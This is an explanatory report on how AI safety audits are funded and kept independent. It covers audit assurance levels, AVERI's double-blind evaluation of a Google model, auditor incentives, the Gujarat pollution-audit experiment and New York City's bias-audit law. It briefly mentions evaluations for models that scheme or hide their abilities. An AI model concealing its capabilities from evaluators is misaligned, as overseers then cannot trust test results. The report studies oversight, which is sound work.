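Brundage and colleagues propose that frontier developers generally start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon move up to AAL-2. They count METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. The highest level is meant to give "treaty-grade" confidence, which might matter if governments agreed on limits for AI and needed to know that companies in other countries were complying.

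The levels widen from one system to the whole company because an accurate audit of a system can still mislead people about the company that built it. For example, a developer might have good controls on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable internal model with broader permissions. An audit report may also become outdated within a week if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter, even though the model itself is the same. And a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

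More thorough audits are much harder to sell. An AAL-1 audit has a clear subject, a fixed length and a report at the end. At AAL-3, the company has to give a lead auditor and many subcontractors access for years and let them investigate whatever worries them. A customer choosing a chatbot for its sales department is unlikely to demand that. Governments, insurers or rival developers might have more reason to, because their main concern is what a company could be hiding.

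### Public institutes and donors

Governments often do AI safety work themselves instead of buying it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Both receive public funding, so they can look for dangers that no individual customer would pay to investigate.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because many struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and AI systems change quickly. They propose that private organisations carry out the audits while public authorities set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. This would also avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

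Defence ministries and security agencies are also possible customers, since they need to know whether AI will work in dangerous conditions. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that several factors currently limit both the demand for such services and the supply. To stimulate the wider market, DSIT plans to create an online platform where companies can find information about assurance. It also points out that frameworks and terms vary between sectors and countries. A supplier may therefore have to redo much of its work for each new kind of client, which makes it harder to spread costs.

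Philanthropists fund research and organisations that sell few services. One example is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. It aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal, but it mostly develops standards, tools and pilot projects and does not intend to become a large auditing firm. According to AllMind AI, a website that summarised the launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. That is roughly $460,000 per person per year, including non-pay costs. A multiyear AAL-3 audit of a single developer could plausibly occupy an organisation of that size.

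Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several foundations and individuals among AVERI's donors, along with current and former employees of frontier AI companies. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and so has its own uses for good audits. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of the money.

Other non-profits have raised larger sums. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised more than $30 million from several funders. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its *Funders* page lists about $26 million in grants during 2026 from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. The grants include $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. The tracker is free to use, which makes it valuable to policymakers but difficult to run as a business. These grants may cover several years of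 work, so they aren't directly comparable with a company's annual revenue.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* uses the public-good argument to justify funding academics and non-profits to do basic safety research. A foundation tends to favour explanations that make foundations necessary, but this one fits the economic theory.

There may be fewer donors than organisations they support. Coefficient Giving funds AVERI and Epoch AI, and it has made a multi-year commitment to OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for testing confidential AI systems. A change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could affect several pieces of infrastructure at once.

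### The double-blind pilot

OpenMined's software was central to an experiment that AVERI, Google and others described in August 2026. They wanted to keep an evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the developer's model weights secret from the evaluator. An evaluator that tests a commercial model usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers. If those questions leak into later training, even by accident, the model may do well because it has seen the test before. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers guard their weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outsider unprotected frontier weights to keep a test secret.

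A developer and an evaluator can run a test in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Both must approve the code before it runs, and they agree in advance who will receive the results. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that this matches the software it expected before the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.

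Each side may also want to hide some of its code, so the evaluator may have to approve a program it can't fully read. The proposed solution is to restrict the hidden parts to approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the developer's program can't leak the questions, without learning how it works.

AVERI used this arrangement to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model. The questions came from a reserve held by MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, and no AI model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the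 evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either.

The technical report gives more caveats. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict everything that ran, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they got an identical copy. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, but Google owned both the computers and the model under test, and its own services signed and verified the fingerprint. The pilot made cheating much harder, but it still required trust in Google.

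The computing was comparatively easy. The test needed only one advanced AI chip, and Nvidia, the chip's maker, had earlier measured a slowdown from encryption of less than 5%. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used an old public model and five sample questions, the secure computation took just over a minute. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the people needed to negotiate legal agreements and review code. Much of that work is the same for a short test as for a long one. Standard contracts and automatic checks could eventually make it routine. Technical work also remains, because the largest models need many connected chips.

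AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. When someone asked whether Google DeepMind had paid, Brundage replied that "AVERI didn't take any compensation for this work". Neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score, so customers couldn't use the test to choose between this model and another. The public did get a method that other evaluators can use. OpenMined had spent nearly a decade developing the software, with help from donors and early funding from technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. A business would have found it difficult to wait that long for its first such test, especially an unpaid one.

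### Should safety services make a profit?

One argument for companies is that a business selling a useful test can reinvest the revenue and hire more people without persuading a foundation each time. It may also offer salaries that governments can't match. BlueDot made a similar case in its essay on safety startups, citing money, customer feedback and distribution. Apollo argues that a specialist outside evaluator can build expertise in scheming and use it across several developers, which may not want to maintain large teams of their own for a problem so distant from their products. This works only if enough developers become clients.

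Auditors paid by their clients have an incentive to give them what they want, which may be a quick, reassuring report. Brundage favours more demand for audits but worries about auditors producing many poor ones to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A non-profit has less reason to do this, but it can still feel pressure to please developers, because it may need their permission to see anything important and might not be invited back if it embarrasses them. Its donors can also lose interest, or favour novel research over repeating the same test every month.

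For-profit firms seem best suited to services whose failure would harm the buyer, such as security for a company's own AI systems. They could also address rarer and larger dangers if insurers or laws gave someone a reason to pay. Until then, most work on catastrophic risk will probably need public or charitable money, though governments and foundations can use that money to hire private companies.

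Some non-profits already charge. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it bills the private companies it advises because it does not want to subsidise them, and that it gives discounts to public bodies and other non-profits. MINT Lab reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts credits for using their models. AVERI's policy removes an obvious conflict of interest but would be expensive to apply on a large scale. If AVERI tested Google's models every month on the pilot's terms, its donors would be paying a regular business cost for one of the world's richest companies.

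## Can auditors stay honest when the audited company pays them?

An auditor's statement that an AI company's safeguards work is worth paying for only if readers believe the auditor would have reported a failure just as readily. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and it usually wants a good report. The auditor can provide one without lying by picking easier tests, accepting the company's explanations too quickly, or putting the worst finding in an appendix.

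*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, and review by a second team that reports to the same managers ranks just above it. A separate organisation that the audited company pays ranks higher, and most outside audits of algorithms are currently of this kind. The top grade is for auditors that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that have enforceable rights of access.

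### What strictness costs

Suppose an AI company pays an auditor $5 million a year. If the auditor is strict, there is a 40% chance that the company will switch auditors, so being strict has an expected cost of $2 million. If the auditor is lax, it keeps the client, but there is a 5% chance that someone will expose it, perhaps after an accident reveals a fault it should have found, and that its other clients will then leave. If those clients pay $20 million a year, being lax has an expected cost of only $1 million, so the auditor does better by being lax. If they pay $45 million, that cost rises to $2.25 million, and the auditor does better by being strict.

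In general, strictness pays when

*q × W > p × F*

where *F* is the client's fee, *p* the chance that a strict auditor loses it, *W* the revenue from other clients, and *q* the chance of exposure. With the probabilities above, *W* has to be more than eight times *F*, which means that no client can supply more than about 11% of the auditor's revenue. That happens to be close to the benchmarks in other professions. Brundage and colleagues report that these typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

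An auditor of frontier AI would struggle to stay below such a limit. If five developers each paid $5 million, a firm that audited all five would have $20 million in revenue from the other four when auditing any one of them, which is the case in which laxity is profitable. It would need ten clients of that size to have $45 million from the others. Raising everyone's fees doesn't help, because the temptation grows along with the revenue at risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also work for non-frontier companies.

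The 5% chance of exposure is optimistic for rare disasters. Customers will probably complain if an auditor overlooks a common fault, but an auditor that overlooks a small chance of catastrophe may never be found out. If the chance of exposure were 1%, the auditor would need more than $200 million of other revenue for strictness to be more profitable than leniency. The formula also assumes that clients leave a discredited auditor, but some might prefer a lenient one and stay until buyers, insurers or regulators stopped accepting its reports.

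Having many clients doesn't fully protect an auditor's honesty either. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had a lot to lose. A likely explanation is that the people who handle a big account depend on it much more than their firm does. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, which puts some of the reputational risk on the person making the judgement.

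The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, under which payment must not depend on an audit's results. This rule is sensible, but it wouldn't remove the pressure on the auditor in the example, which receives this year's $5 million whatever it finds but risks losing next year's contract.

### How much a certifier reveals

An honest certifier may still tell buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that chooses how much of its findings to publish. In a class of markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

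The four AI models in the earlier hospital example show why. They were worth $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 to the hospital. Suppose they now cost nothing to supply, each developer makes one sale, and a single certifier passes all four for a fee of $30,000 each. A certified model sells for the average value of $70,000, which leaves its developer $40,000 after the fee. The hospital assumes the worst about any uncertified model and would offer $40,000 for it, so no developer gains by refusing certification. The certifier makes $120,000 without telling the hospital which models are better. If it published each model's exact value, it could make at most $60,000, because the developers of the weaker models would pay little or nothing.

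Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival certifier could offer the developer of the best model a certificate stating the model's true value. Once that developer left the original certifier, the average value of the remaining models would fall, and the developer of the next best model would want to leave too.

*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that companies have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But such a certifier also gives them no reason to improve their products, so it has to reveal something if quality depends on their effort. The paper finds that a somewhat vague certificate can sometimes keep the certifier honest and lead companies to invest more in quality than full disclosure would. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, by Albano and Lizzeri, likewise finds that a monopoly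 certifier will give imprecise signals of quality when producers choose how good to make their products.

An AI certificate that says only "meets the standard" therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if every developer has one. It rewards developers for meeting the standard but not for exceeding it. But the economic model may overstate the certifier's power. Roberto Corrao, an economist, finds that Lizzeri's result does not extend to certifiers that rely on information from the companies they rate. AI auditors generally rely on such information, so a developer may have more influence over its auditor than a manufacturer has over a laboratory that can buy and test its product.

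### Shopping for a good report

Credit ratings are a well-known case where having the assessed party pay the assessor went wrong. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the issuers of the debt have paid them. Many top-rated products failed in the 2008 financial crisis. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) later modelled two conflicts of interest. An agency may understate risk to attract business, and an issuer may collect several ratings but buy only the most favourable.

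Shopping for ratings misleads investors even if every agency rates honestly. Suppose an AI auditor wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. If the developer of such a model hires three of these auditors and publishes only the best report, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. The confidential contracts common in AI evaluation would make this hard to detect.

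Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, and when the expected damage to their reputation is smaller. Both conditions are more likely in a boom, so the model predicts worse ratings then. In the model, ratings shopping also makes two competing agencies less efficient than one, if their rating policies are the same. Camanho, Deb and Liu similarly find in *Credit Rating and Competition* (2010) that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings under competition than under monopoly.

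In Lizzeri's model, certifiers stick to the disclosure policies they announce, so they compete by revealing more. Rating agencies can inflate their ratings, and issuers can hide the ones they dislike, which leads agencies to compete by being generous. AI auditing today looks more like the ratings market. Brundage and colleagues want a larger and more varied pool of auditors because it would bring in expertise and new methods. It would also give developers more auditors to shop among, unless someone else chose the auditor.

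Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that every rating an agency produces becomes public. An AI version might require developers to register each audit when they commission it and publish at least its conclusion. Developers could then no longer hire three auditors and disclose only the most favorable audit, although an auditor could still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again.

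### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence about changing auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the normal system, each plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one would have cost many auditors around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

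Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, in collaboration with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
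2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

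Late in the second year, the researchers also had a sample of the plants under the old rules re-checked, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the re-checks, 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

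The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under those rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings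 over ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

The experiment tested all four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The parts probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment wouldn't achieve much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

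In the earlier example, random assignment removes the 40% chance that the auditor will lose its client by being strict, while re-checks raise the chance of exposure above 5%. A 20% chance of exposure would make strictness more profitable than leniency for the auditor with $20 million of other revenue, even if the client could still leave.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The lesson that applies best to AI is that ordinary safeguards can fail. Gujarat already required auditors to be qualified, had compulsory rotation and could strike auditors off, yet auditors still invented readings. Similar rules for AI auditors might accomplish little if developers still chose their auditors and nobody repeated the auditors' work.

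AI audits are harder to repeat than pollution audits. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney. It can also rerun a fixed set of questions on a saved version of a model, which a regulator could arrange fairly cheaply. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer's managers take warnings seriously, or whether a test would reveal that a model was hiding its abilities. Paying auditors for agreeing with each other on such matters could encourage them to give the conventional answer.

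Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI employ only a few hundred people for this work. Many specialise in one danger, such as biological weapons or deception. An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas a pollution auditor needs about a day per visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. That would save money but give the auditor and the client more time to become comfortable with each other.

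A developer might reasonably object, for security reasons, to giving access to its model weights to an auditor it hadn't chosen. It could have a right to reject auditors with poor security, but it could easily use that veto to choose its auditor. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because bad readings led to punishment, so accurate AI audits may change little unless someone acts on them.

### When an evaluator sells second chances

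*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen when an organisation that ranks AI models becomes a business serving the companies it ranks. The simulation has six fictional developers, 51 groups of consumers, four kinds of funder, a regulator and a media outlet, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. In some runs the developers, funders and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others a large language model makes their decisions.

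In the "evaluator capture" version, developers can pay to submit up to ten versions of a model each round, and only the best score counts. Those that pay also learn early what new tests will reward. The evaluator never falsifies a score, but every score contains some luck, so the best of ten will usually overstate how good a model is. In a similar real case noted by Dave and colleagues, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing its Llama 4 models.

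Some results were unexpected. The market became more concentrated in the 30 comparisons with fixed rules, though this could easily have been chance, and less concentrated in the two comparisons with a language model. The fixed-rule version had also suggested that capture would move customers towards developers that invest in safety. But when a language model made the decisions, a developer called Apex gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its spending by about 2 points. Average safety spending across the market fell by about 1 point. Apex didn't have the richest parent company, and Dave and colleagues attribute its success to making good use of the extra submissions.

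The gap between published scores and how well the models met consumers' needs widened slightly in both language-model comparisons, as expected. Two comparisons are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses about real markets. They also removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which maximizes the effect of repeated submissions. The simulation is probably most useful for showing how an evaluator can sell something that distorts its rankings without giving any client a dishonest score. Publishing every attempt, as Bolton and colleagues recommend for credit ratings, would remove much of the distortion.

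### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well they work. They think models in which insurers or regulators pay deserve particular attention, and they wanted the industry to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

| Who pays | Who would choose the auditor | Main weakness |
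|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The insurer | Little interest in harms it doesn't cover |
| Regulator's pool | The regulator | Needs expertise and protection from political pressure |
| Business customers | The customers, perhaps as a group | Each would rather let another customer pay |
| Industry levy | An industry body or an independent fund | Developers may all prefer a lenient auditor |
| Audited company, with no choice of auditor | A regulator or an independent body | The company may still control access |

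An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report more than a flattering one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance for this reason. It points out that AI developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers under several recent proposals for licensing private ones. Some advocates of insurance have a stake in it. Two of Brundage's co-authors on the auditing paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the history of cyberattack insurance gives reason for doubt. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify its customers' precautions. An insurer that can't tell whether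 a client is careful may simply raise everyone's premiums.

Business customers, who appear to buy most AI assurance already, could pay for audits of developers. A developer would then have less leverage over its auditor, but less incentive to disclose. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain in *Certification and Market Transparency* that a missing certificate counts against a product only when the seller buys the certificates. For example, if a hospital is responsible for commissioning audits, a model may be unaudited just because the hospital hasn't commissioned one yet.

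Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. No single developer could then reward a friendly assessor with another contract. Developers might still collectively prefer a less critical fund manager, so the non-profit's independence would depend heavily on who appoints its board and whether companies can stop contributing.

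Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. In the worked example, the $5 million fee tempts the auditor only because the developer can take it away. If the developer had to pay the same amount every year to whichever auditor a regulator assigned, it would have no contract to withhold. This "pay but not select" arrangement wouldn't require charity or taxes, a considerable advantage over asking donors to fund every audit. The Gujarat experiment is consistent with this arrangement working but doesn't test it directly, since a central fund paid those auditors.

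### Access is also a form of payment

Evaluators that take no money from developers, such as AVERI, still depend on them for access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep it. A non-profit's mission can give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, because its research needs that access. The worked example applies here with little change. If losing access would set back a non-profit's research as much as losing $5 million a year, a 40% chance of losing access would tempt it to soften its findings as much as the same chance of losing a fee of that size.

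Changing who pays auditors won't keep them honest unless they also have a right of access to the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion and say so, as financial auditors do. They also want standard contracts, so that evaluators don't each have to negotiate terms with a much larger company. Both measures would discourage developers from shutting out critics, though the first small evaluator to use them would still be taking a risk.

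Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest even when their organisation has none. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would audit, or might want to work there. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They would also normally impose a waiting period on people who move between a developer and an auditor. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest hiring a developer's recent employees as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks.

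*Who Audits Whom* adds two non-financial threats to independence. First, the developer, or whoever hosts its systems, could alter the evidence without the auditor noticing, in which case even full access to the model's inner workings isn't enough. The second can affect even honest auditors if they use AI to do some of the checking. If the auditor's AI is built on the same model as the system it is checking, the two may share blind spots. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, that rises to 5.5%.

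## What do ethics audits sell, and what happened when New York City required bias audits?

An ethics audit checks whether an organisation's conduct matches a set of moral principles, often ones it chose itself. In a technical safety test, by contrast, the tester asks a system questions and grades the answers, as AVERI did with Google's model. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients to see first. A technical tester would run old patient records through the software and count its mistakes. An ethics auditor would be more likely to ask who approved the software, whether they knew where its training data came from, and who would notice if it kept failing one group of patients.

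Mökander and Floridi (2022) explain in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* that an ethics audit can examine a process, part of an organisation or a technical system. Outcomes are the hardest to check. Researchers have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, and some of them conflict, so an auditor can't just look up the right one. An audit of processes avoids this problem and needs less confidential data. But it can only show how carefully a company builds and manages its systems, and a careful company's system may still treat people badly.

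### AstraZeneca's audit

Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months watching the drug company AstraZeneca prepare for and undergo an ethics audit. AstraZeneca published its ethics principles, on matters such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, in November 2020. A year later it hired a professional services firm to assess how far its staff had adopted them. The auditors reviewed the company's overall arrangements and looked at selected projects in depth. They asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. Some employees were surprised that the auditors didn't examine any code, data sets or model outputs, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

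AstraZeneca's audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one employee's working year. The preparation took more staff time, with about four full-time staff coordinating the company's work on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The company needed more than six months to write its principles and another year to spread them. When the audit took place, some employees still hadn't heard of the document explaining how to apply them. AstraZeneca had annual sales of $26 billion and could easily afford this work.

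Deciding what to audit was difficult too. One manager objected that the team used only standard statistics and had no AI projects. AstraZeneca's guidance addressed this with examples. The rules excluded an ordinary statistical test during data analysis but covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial. But the company had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects they inspected.

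Outside suppliers were another obstacle. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee said that an outside partner held it and had not shared it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if ethics rules apply only to systems a company builds itself, the company may outsource the sensitive ones. New York City later had both problems, because employers decided which tools the rules covered and vendors held the data.

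### What clients hope to gain

AstraZeneca hoped that its principles would strengthen its brand, and that the procedures behind them would help it obey current laws and prepare for new ones. Clients may also want to find faults early. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that fixing a software bug can cost up to 15 times more during testing than during design. Some gains go to people within the company, since a department that runs an ethics programme may get a bigger budget and more authority.

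The AstraZeneca case offers the most evidence for internal change. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures they could show the auditors. Several interviewees worried that staff were concentrating too much on the audit itself. But Mökander and Floridi deliberately did not measure the audit's effects on AI systems, so the case isn't evidence that it caught faults early or paid for itself. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. The estimate about bugs comes from ordinary software, and an audit that tests no models will miss many bugs. The audit also couldn't do much for the company's reputation directly, because its intended readers were decision-makers inside AstraZeneca.

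Auditors and their clients advertise the legal and commercial benefits of audits. The chief executive of BABL AI, an audit firm, writes in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* that its reports are "designed to hold up to regulatory scrutiny". Harver, which sells software for assessing job applicants, had BABL AI audit a product for New York City's law. The public version of BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) presents the result as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". That claim is useful in a sales pitch, but complying with the law doesn't show that a tool is fair, because the law sets no standard of fairness.

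### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

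The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Selection includes passing an early stage, such as CV screening. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

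Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, but it requires employers to publish the ratio even if it is as high as 0.95. An employer whose tool scores 0.75 can keep using the tool by publishing the figure every year.

An impact ratio can also make a hiring process look fairer than it is. When a tool gives applicants scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose half the men and half the women do, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, and that includes 12% of the men but 8% of the women, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.67.

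Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, which gives a reassuring ratio of 0.85. It also rejects 300 people who didn't state their sex. If all of them were women, the true ratio would be about 0.65. That is the worst case, but in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) find that many of the tools in the published reports could fall below 0.8 once missing applicants are taken into account.

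Auditors have a lot of discretion over everything else. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out data from certain periods if the report says so.

### A small market

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early check on the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

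The share of employers that broke the law could be lower than 95%, because 124 of the 391 had no vacancy in New York City at the time and others may not have used a covered tool. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students would have missed any notice that arrived only after an application. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

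Later searches found more reports, but still not many. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law may not cover much of this software use.

The law created some business for auditors. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from a company that sells bias audits, reports that three firms produced more than half of the published reports. Employers can save money by relying on their software vendor's audit, and the 18 reports in the Cornell study included only 13 distinct ones. The required calculations are simple enough to automate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software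 that the audit firm Eticas built to do them. Automation makes compliance cheaper, but it probably also pushes auditors to compete on price, since the law gives employers no credit for a deeper investigation.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The city had made employers responsible for the audits because many vendors are based elsewhere, but an employer that rents a tool may not control the information its auditor needs. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law requires only a report, auditors who wanted to help clients reduce discrimination had to find a way to sell that work separately.

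### Why did so few employers publish?

Some employers were probably right that the law didn't cover them. It applies only when a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Two employers using the same software can disagree about whether they need an audit, depending on how much weight they say they give its output. Groves and colleagues find that industry lobbying narrowed this definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

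Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey in the Cornell study, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law may be that narrow, but an employer that wanted to avoid an audit would also say this. The other 365 didn't reply, and they might have had answers they were less willing to give. One employer said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so an audit law can discourage the use of AI without producing any audits.

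Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients paid for audits but declined to publish them, even though the law covered their tools. The law's narrow definition can't explain these cases. An employer with a bad result has a good reason to keep it private, because the law offers no protection from lawsuits, where the published figures could be used as evidence of discrimination.

The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, possibly most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues caution that they can't prove employers are hiding bad results. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and the auditors' clients may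 not be typical.

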